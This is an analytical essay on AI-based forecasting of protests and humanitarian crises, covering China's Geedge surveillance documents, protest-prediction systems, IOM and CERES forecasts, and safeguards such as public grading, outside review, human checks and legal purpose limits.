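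Such systems monitor political activists, among others. In *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) report on a study in which C4ADS, an American research organisation, examined about 346,000 purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The "Five Poisons" are the groups that the Communist Party treats as threats to its existence, including pro-democracy activists and ethnic and religious minorities.

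### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor and monitor the internet. A large set of its internal documents appeared online in September 2025. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) describe what their team at Vanderbilt University found in the documents.

A firewall can block a website or record that a phone tried to visit it. Geedge's designs went further by combining each citizen's internet traffic, location data and social connections in a single profile. Minutes and progress reports show that its researchers then explored whether large language models could interpret this data. They wanted to link people's movements to their online activity in real time. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that activity included the films they watched and the books they read. The goal was to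 profile "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next, and with whom.

The most recent documents date from 2024, and Benson and Goldstein could not establish how well the technology worked. They think it may predict less accurately than its designers hoped. NDTV's statement that Geedge is "on the verge" of predicting who will become a dissenter therefore goes beyond the evidence. Geedge has exported systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but this is better evidence for the spread of monitoring than for the spread of prediction.

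A shortage of chips seems to have slowed the work. The United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The chipmaker Nvidia then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the A800, but the US restricted those a year later. In 2024 Geedge's researchers discussed "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). They then turned to knowledge graphs, which need much less computing power, and also looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they had.

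Benson and Goldstein use this to argue for stricter export controls. The documents support a link between the shortage and the change of plan, but they can't show how much of the shortage came from the controls. Chinese technology companies were also buying far more chips at the time. The documents also don't show what Geedge has done since 2024. Benson and Goldstein expect China to find ways round the controls, and see the benefit as a delay that gives other countries time to prepare.

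### Do the systems work?

Chinese leaders have wanted to predict unrest for at least ten years. Defense One's *Thanks, America! How China's Newest Software Could Predict, Track, and Crush Dissent* (2016) reported that the government was building software to do this using data on people's jobs, pastimes and habits. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reported that the country's security chief briefed top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict unrest.

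ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined 76,000 procurement notices and found that officials had only partly coordinated their surveillance equipment, with uncertain results. Rinaldi and Mei (2026) still describe a fragmented bureaucracy in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, and they see AI as a way to work around that fragmentation rather than fix it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that better technology won't solve the main problems. One is that local officials, who have to meet stability targets, have a reason to hide signs of trouble when Beijing wants calm and to exaggerate them when it wants vigilance. A model trained on their reports will learn both distortions.

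Citizens also try to avoid detection by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. In November 2022, people protesting against COVID-19 lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor.

Heavy-handed use can itself anger people. In 2022, bank customers in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings planned to travel to a protest, and local officials reportedly turned the customers' health codes red. These phone codes were supposed to show a person's risk of spreading COVID-19, and a red one stopped them from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian think grievances like this contributed to the "White Paper" protests later that year, after which the government abruptly dropped many COVID-19 restrictions.

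ASPI reports that the authorities still tracked down people who took part in the same protests and visited them at home, even some who had covered their faces and had no contact with police. The surveillance network failed to prevent the protests but helped the authorities punish people for taking part. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying a known suspect than at picking future dissidents out of a population.

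Iran's experience was similar. It installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions joined protests across the country. The government survived by killing protesters, possibly more than 30,000, rather than through camera surveillance.

These examples may make surveillance look weaker than it is, because the protests it prevented are not visible. If police quietly warned off the organisers of 50 marches and missed one that filled the streets, outsiders would probably hear only about the failure.

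Anastasopoulos and Lian's strongest argument is that false alarms would far outnumber real threats. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the government. It would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 people who are no threat. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

Only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged would be a real threat, but acting on the whole list still makes sense to a government that thinks missing one threat is at least 1,000 times as bad as harassing one innocent person. False alarms would restrain it only if they hurt the government itself, such as by wasting police time or angering the public. Benson and Goldstein point out that even inaccurate predictions can spread fear, since anyone might be on the list.

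Crowd alarms avoid most of this problem, because crowds are far more common than dissidents and cameras can detect them. Police who want to stop protests may therefore find the simple alarms that towns are already buying more useful than the ambitious profiles Geedge was trying to develop.

### Should anyone forecast protests?

Muthiah and colleagues, who built EMBERS, defend forecasting partly because they see protest as a useful message to the government. Elections are rarely decided by a single issue, and people can answer a poll without giving anything up, so neither shows how strongly people feel. Muthiah and colleagues argue that people show this when they give up a day's work to march. If a government expected the march and dealt with the grievance first, it could spare everyone the lost work and the danger that a few violent people would provoke a clash.

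Unrest forecasts rely largely on what people write before a march, and posting a tweet takes little more effort than answering a poll. A government that responded to every forecast would hear most from the people who post most. It might also encourage groups to threaten protests they did not intend to hold.

Muthiah and colleagues also suggest that forecasts could ease some transitions from dictatorship to democracy. They cite theories that dictatorships collapse rather than negotiate because rulers don't know what citizens really think. A credible forecast of unrest could persuade a ruler to negotiate in time. Authoritarian governments in Brazil, Chile and six other Latin American countries did negotiate transitions without a civil war.

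But those governments managed it before EMBERS existed, and the same forecast could encourage a ruler to do the opposite. A ruler who learns that a protest will be small, or that it depends on three organisers, may decide that arrests are easier than talks. Forecasts are also likely to be least reliable in dictatorships, where people have the strongest reasons to hide their opinions.

Corrado Scognamillo, whose team at the UN Development Programme uses conflict forecasts, told The Economist that predictions of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down before anything has happened, whether or not the predictions are right. Forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. When the UN's migration agency published a forecast of how many Somalis would flee their homes, it made the locations less precise.

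Scognamillo's objection would still apply if forecasts were more accurate. While a famine warning does harm mainly when it is wrong or ignored, a protest forecast can do the most harm when it is right and police act on it, because they know where to find the protesters. For example, the EMBERS alert for Caracas in February 2014 named the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the protest's "major players". EMBERS sent its alerts to American analysts, but the same message could have helped Venezuelan police decide whom to arrest.

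Both sides could therefore be right about different governments. Muthiah and colleagues' remedy for abuse is transparent and accountable government. Under such a government, a forecast may well lead to talks, but the danger is greatest where the remedy is missing. Forecasters can't easily keep their methods from unaccountable governments, since anyone can read a published paper.

### Monitoring protests in democracies

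Democracies monitor protests too. Most of the countries that EMBERS watched for US intelligence were democracies, and their citizens had no say in the monitoring. The forecasting hub for Germany's defence ministry will look for clues in images of protesters gathering, holding their ground and dispersing. In the United States, Dataminr alerted police to peaceful protests, and police in Philadelphia have searched for posts opposing data centres.

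People in democracies have better ways to object. Moscow metro cameras identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and he took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in 2023 the court found that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violated the right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court by then, but the ruling sets a precedent for the court's remaining member states.

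A forecast is harder to challenge in court than identification by camera. Glukhin could show that cameras had identified him personally, but someone who arrives at a square, finds it full of police and goes home may never know that the police were there because of a forecast. The EU's ban on some predictions of crime wouldn't help either, because it covers only predictions about particular people.

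### Does leaving out the recommendation protect anyone?

Suppose a system forecasts a 70% chance that bus drivers will strike at a depot on Friday. The labour ministry could open talks with them, and a hospital could arrange other transport for its staff. The police can't raise the drivers' pay, but they could send officers to keep the peace, or they could watch the drivers, block the entrance or detain the organisers the day before. Because the system makes no recommendation, the police decide which of these to do.

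Other evidence is only somewhat reassuring. In the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, participants resisted a biased model better when it gave them flags instead of recommendations. But those participants could choose to send medical help, an option that police forces mostly lack. In Chicago, commanders received a list of people at risk with very little guidance, and officers searched it for suspects.

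A recommendation could even protect protesters, for example by advising police to keep the route clear, send officers whom the organisers know and arrest nobody in advance. A system that only issues warnings leaves out such advice along with the harmful kind. Whether police would follow protective advice depends on their orders and on who can punish them for ignoring it.

Police forces use the advisory label to reassure the public. On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, their camera network. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the force described the AI features as only investigative tools. The police said officers will review what the system flags and use other methods of investigation before deciding what to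 do.

The police also said that the network would help safeguard national security. Tatlow and Feng report that Hong Kong authorities have punished nearly 2,000 people for political crimes since 2019. An officer who checks a flag may notice that the camera has misidentified a passer-by, but the check does not protect a protester whom the camera has identified correctly.

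## Which safeguards are proposed, and what do they prevent?

Protecting people from a correct identification has to start before any human check, by not collecting or publishing information that points to them.

### Publishing less about the people at risk

On 1 April 2026 the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, forecast that conflict, drought or flooding would force 304,362 people in Somalia to flee by the end of June. The Economist noted that the agency reduced the geographic detail in the published forecast. A detailed map could show an armed group where to find families who had just fled, or prompt a town to turn them away, but aid agencies need the same detail to decide where to put tents.

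IOM hasn't always made that choice. Its *Somalia Movement Projections Dashboard* gave estimates for single districts in late 2024, and its forecast for October to December 2026 named towns. allAfrica's *Nearly 874,000 Face Flood Displacement in Somalia* (2026) reports that about 229,000 people were at risk in Beletweyne and 82,000 in Gaalkacyo. Naming the towns probably did more good than harm, because IOM expected flooding to cause 92% of the displacement and people in a flood's path need warning. IOM also needed donors' attention, since it had only 14.4% of the $16.62 million it was asking for, according to Xinhua's *IOM warns Somalia floods could displace 874,000 people* (2026).

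The April forecast was too high. The UN refugee agency's factsheet *Somalia Refugees and Internally Displaced People* (2026) gives about 217,000 new displacements for April to June. The table compares IOM's forecast with two simple baselines.

| Forecast for April–June 2026 | Displacements | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IOM's forecast | 304,362 | About 87,000 too high |
| Same as January–March 2026 | 511,797 | About 295,000 too high |
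| Same as April–June 2025 | 76,000 | About 141,000 too low |

IOM's forecast was about 40% too high, although one of its data scientists had said on 20 April that it might be only a few per cent off. It was still much more accurate than either baseline. The first baseline is a little unfair, because UNHCR's *Somalia PSMN Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026) did not come out until late June, so a forecaster on 1 April may not have known the full total.

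The two agencies may also count slightly different things. UNHCR counts displacements, so a family that flees twice could appear twice. The comparison is still reasonable because IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis* (2024) lists UNHCR's displacement records among the inputs to an earlier version of the model.

A national total is easier to predict correctly than the figure for each district. If IOM had expected 10,000 people to flee one district and none to flee its neighbour, and the opposite happened, the total would still be correct even though the tents were in the wrong place. Hiding the local figures made IOM's forecast safer to publish but harder for outsiders to check.

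Nobody seems to have measured whether blurring a map like this protects anyone. Blurring can't protect a whole group that someone wants to target. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, including city blocks. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

CERES, the famine forecasting service described in the first section, also uses no data on individuals and publishes its main forecasts only for whole countries. Pedersen, who built it, lists the national scale as a limitation rather than a safeguard. That seems right for famine, since an aid agency already knows that people in Sudan are hungry and wants to know which province is getting worse.

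### Admitting uncertainty

Pedersen chose the weights in CERES by judgement, so users need to know how much the alert grades depend on them. To test this, Pedersen changed all the weights at random by up to 20% in either direction, 100 times. The alert grade stayed the same every time in 39 of the 43 countries, and CERES flags the other four.

The country in the first section's worked example, which was already in Phase 3 and had an overall stress of 0.45, falls just below the threshold for CERES's top alert. The formula for Phase 4 or worse uses different weights and gives −3.80 + (4.50 × 0.45) + (3.20 × 0.50) = −0.175, or a probability of about 46%. CERES issues its top alert at 50%. If both weights were 5% higher, the probability would be slightly over 50% and the country would move from "Warning" to "Emergency Alert". A donor who knows this has good reason not to treat the two grades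 very differently.

The test could still miss a serious mistake. Random changes to many weights tend to cancel out, but if Pedersen overestimated every danger sign, all the weights would be too high. A weight could also be wrong by much more than 20%.

The probability can also change substantially without changing the grade. In the same example, the chance of Phase 3 or worse is 85%. It falls to 63% if the constant and both weights move 20% in the direction that makes a crisis less likely, and rises to 95% if they move 20% the other way. All three figures are above the 45% needed for a "Warning".

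CERES also gives a range around each probability, calculated by adding random errors to the inputs 2,000 times and taking the middle 90% of the results. Pedersen warns that these ranges are too narrow, partly because they leave out uncertainty about the weights. The calculation also treats errors in rainfall and vegetation as independent, although the two measures have a correlation of about 0.7. If each has a typical error of 0.15 and the model adds them together, the typical error of the sum is 0.21 when the errors are independent, but 0.28 when they have the same correlation as the measures.

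IOM's 2024 model had a similar weakness. Its ranges were meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, but only if its input forecasts of weather and conflict were roughly right. The conflict forecast came from CAST, so an error in CAST could leave the real number outside IOM's range. News reports of IOM's 2026 forecasts mostly gave a single, unrounded number.

Pedersen's paper is unusually open about what nobody has tested, though its disclaimers need checking. On about 17 past cases, CERES had an AUC of 0.84, with a 95% range of 0.63 to 1.00. That range excludes 0.50, the AUC expected by chance, yet Pedersen dismisses the result as consistent with chance. A better reason to ignore it is that Pedersen had used all of these cases to choose the model's weights, so they did not test the model on new data.

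### Grading forecasts in public

Public grading can show users how often a system is wrong, which they can't learn from a disclaimer that it might be. CERES gives every forecast a date and a permanent identifier, stores it in a public ledger and compares it with the official food-security phase 90 days later. Pedersen chose the grading measures in advance and promised never to remove a miss from the ledger. When the paper came out in March 2026, the ledger had no graded forecasts, and the first results were due in May.

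Each week, ACLED also publishes accuracy figures for CAST's earlier forecasts alongside the new forecasts. Such openness was far from universal in 2024, when Rød and colleagues reviewed conflict warning systems and found that access to data and code needed to improve.

Public grading makes it much harder to advertise correct forecasts and ignore wrong ones, but the grading rules can still mislead. CERES makes 43 forecasts a week, so it will reach the 500 needed for its calibration check in 12 weeks. But hunger changes slowly, and official assessments usually appear only every three to six months in each country, so one assessment could grade a dozen nearly identical forecasts. The 500 forecasts would then be closer to 43 independent tests, too few to tell a 70% risk from an 80% one.

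Missing assessments are a worse problem. As Pedersen writes the rule, a crisis counts only if an official report of Phase 3 or worse appears within 30 days of the forecast date, and otherwise the outcome is zero. If war keeps survey teams out of a starving country, a correct forecast of 90% would get a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01. A government could make the forecaster look alarmist by blocking the survey. CERES could avoid this by leaving forecasts ungraded when there is no assessment and publishing how many there are.

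### Review by outsiders

Grading takes time, so the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, also offers reviews that can happen before anyone relies on a model. *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), the first draft of the framework from OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, proposed that outside experts check a model's methods, its ethics and whether aid workers could act on its output.

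The ethics reviewer fills in a grid. Each row is a group with something at stake, such as the people at risk, the donor or the host government. Each column is something that could go wrong, such as a false alarm, a missed crisis or someone gaming the model. The grid shows where the groups' priorities conflict. For example, a donor may find a false alarm unacceptable, while the people at risk fear a missed crisis far more. According to Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, the ethics guidance lists 17 possible problems as a starting point.

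Early trials led the Centre for Humanitarian Data to change its peer review process for predictive models. *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* explains that the first version focused too much on technical documents and risked overlooking what decision-makers needed to know. The revised process has five steps. The builders describe the model, and a technical expert reviews it. The model's users then write down what they will do with the output, an ethics expert reviews that plan, and the centre issues a final report.

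One completed review found serious gaps in OCHA's plan to release money for drought in Burkina Faso if a seasonal forecast predicted poor rain. OCHA's *Model Report* (2022) records that the plan had no way for a person to stop a payment, although an evaluation in Ethiopia had recommended one. The plan also lacked a full analysis of risks and benefits, and it left out the high-risk Est region without a clear reason. The reviewers asked whether the $15 million scheme would take money from more urgent needs, and wanted much more thought about the dangers of working in a country at war.

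An accuracy test would miss problems like these, so the review was worth doing. But the report doesn't show whether OCHA followed the recommendations it lists. The centre that built the model also ran the review process, though the reviewers came from elsewhere.

The framework is also voluntary. Under the 2019 draft, the model's owner or user requested the review and decided whether to publish the results, and the reviewers worked unpaid. An organisation with a bad model could therefore avoid review or keep the findings private. Reviews can also come late. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* on CAST appeared in September 2024, more than a year after CAST's forecasts for Ceará. Pedersen launched CERES before getting an independent review, but plans to get one before updating its weights.

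The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes a model that predicts, one to three years ahead, how many people will be displaced from a country by conflict and other pressures. Technical reviewers found it well documented but unable to capture sudden displacement. The centre then postponed the ethics review because nobody had yet decided what actions the forecasts would lead to, which shows a flaw in applying the review framework to advisory-only systems.

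This rule is reasonable for an exploratory model, but an advisory-only system may never have a defined action. It could go without an ethics review for years while its users acted on its forecasts however they liked. It would be better to review the likely uses, including harmful ones, and to do so again when a real user appeared. Chicago's police, for example, could have asked beforehand what officers would do with a list of names and no instructions.

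### The trouble with requiring a human check

A common safeguard is to have a person check the forecast before anyone acts on it. The University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution* warns that relying on algorithms alone to forecast famine could lead to serious errors in conflict zones and places with little data. Someone who knows the area may notice that a price jumped because a market moved, not because food ran out.

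Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiments on risk scores described earlier, thinks requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people are generally bad at this oversight, because they often miss a model's mistakes and also overrule it when it is right. The second is that the requirement makes a flawed tool look safe, so a government can adopt software that would otherwise be hard to defend. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the official who approved the output instead of the people who bought or built the system.

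Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm at all for a given decision, and to show evidence that its staff could oversee the algorithm properly, before putting it to use. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Some human reviewers do catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and experience of doing the job without a score. Online experiments may make oversight look worse than it is because their volunteers have neither.

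This is good evidence about one office, but it doesn't justify a general rule that a person must approve every output. Green would require an agency to have this sort of evidence before it relies on its staff.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved in an automated decision to explain it, take responsibility for it or slow it down, as well as to catch errors. They want the law to state which of these roles the person has. An official who never spots a faulty forecast could still explain to a village why its aid went elsewhere. But if an agency has told the public that its staff will catch mistakes, it can't excuse the ones they miss by saying that they explain decisions well.

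Green's objection is especially serious for advisory-only systems, because calling a system "advisory" implies that a person will exercise judgement, but the builder doesn't have to show that anyone does. An agency could test this by mixing a few deliberately wrong forecasts into its staff's work, in a setting where nobody would act on them, and counting how many the staff caught.

It is harder to decide whether people should be able to stop a payment that a forecast has triggered. The Burkina Faso reviewers wanted someone to have that power, which would help if a sensor failed or fighting made delivery dangerous. But it could also let nervous officials wait too long, as happened in Somalia in 2011. One compromise is to let people stop a payment only for reasons written down in advance, and to send the money if they do nothing.

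### Keeping a system to its purpose

None of these checks prevents a good forecast from reaching the wrong people. The usual safeguards against function creep try to control the data and who can use it:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose limit | Staff quietly adding a new use | Another law overrides it |
| Separate data stores | Easy matching of health and police records | Someone orders a copy |
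| Access logs | Searches that nobody knows about | Nobody reads the logs |
| Fresh approval for each new use | Gradual widening without debate | Every request looks reasonable by itself |
| End date | Old data finding a new purpose | Officials extend it, or copies survive |

Two Australian apps from the pandemic show how much the form of a limit on what data may be used for can matter. Both held health data that police might want, though neither made forecasts.

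Australia's COVIDSafe app recorded which phones had been near each other. In May 2020 Parliament made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to use the data for almost anything except contact tracing. The ban also overrode other laws that would have let police demand the data. The intelligence agencies' watchdog later found that the agencies had picked up some of the data while collecting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. A new government shut the app down in August 2022.

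Western Australia's contact-tracing app, SafeWA, recorded which shops and restaurants people visited. The state government had told people that the records were for contact tracing, but no special law protected the records. Police used their ordinary powers to obtain them for criminal investigations, including a murder case. The premier asked police to stop, but they had acted legally and did not agree. The state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. Singapore had a similar experience with its app, TraceTogether, but its new law permitted police use for serious crimes.

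The contrast between COVIDSafe and SafeWA suggests that a purpose limit needs a law that explicitly overrides police powers, but two cases can't prove it. COVIDSafe's limit may also have been easier to uphold. The app found only two infected people whom ordinary contact tracers had missed, so its data may not have been worth breaking the law for, whereas SafeWA's records covered most people who went out in Perth.

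Purpose limits can also conflict with public grading. Anyone can download CERES's forecasts and check them, and its licence allows unrestricted reuse. Pedersen accepts that people with no humanitarian purpose may use them, because open release also widens access and allows independent scrutiny. That is reasonable for a national famine forecast, which would give a hostile user little help, but it would be dangerous for a forecast of which street a protest will start in. A protest forecasting system could withhold its forecasts from outside graders until after the event, although even old forecasts could reveal which groups were being monitored.

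### Which safeguards last

The safeguards differ in whom they bind and how easily a new government could remove them. The table applies to systems that a public agency runs or pays for.

| Safeguard | Does it bind the builder? | Does it bind the user? | Does it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | Yes, if a law or contract requires it | Users can't search data that doesn't exist | Yes for the past, but a new government can start collecting |
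| Coarser maps | Usually the publisher's choice | Only those without the detailed version | The next publisher can reverse it |
| Ranges and disclaimers | Usually voluntary | No, users can ignore them | Only in copies already published |
| Public grading | Yes, once others have copies of the forecasts | No | Old grades survive, but new ones need funding |
| Outside review | Only if a funder or law requires it | Only if they must follow the agreed plan | Not if it is voluntary |
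| Human check | The builder may have to make checking possible | Yes, though they may do it badly | Only if a law protects it |
| Purpose limit in a policy | Only as long as the agency keeps it | Weakly | A minister can change it |
| Purpose limit in a law | Yes, if the law covers them | Yes, if the law covers them | Until lawmakers change it |
| End date with deletion | Yes, if a law or contract requires it | Yes, once every copy is gone | Yes, after deletion |

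Most safeguards for builders are promises about the forecast, and they do little to restrain a user with bad intentions. A police force can read a careful uncertainty range and still arrest protest organisers. Rules on users matter more in such cases, but the legal duties described earlier mostly concern forecasts about individuals.

Voluntary safeguards also depend on continued funding. An agency that can switch off a whole warning system, as USAID did with FEWS NET, can just as easily stop grading its forecasts or paying for reviews.

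Even a law can fail when a government is frightened enough. Under American law, answers to the 1940 census were confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942 for the war. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese descent in the Washington area, which it could do because it still had the forms.
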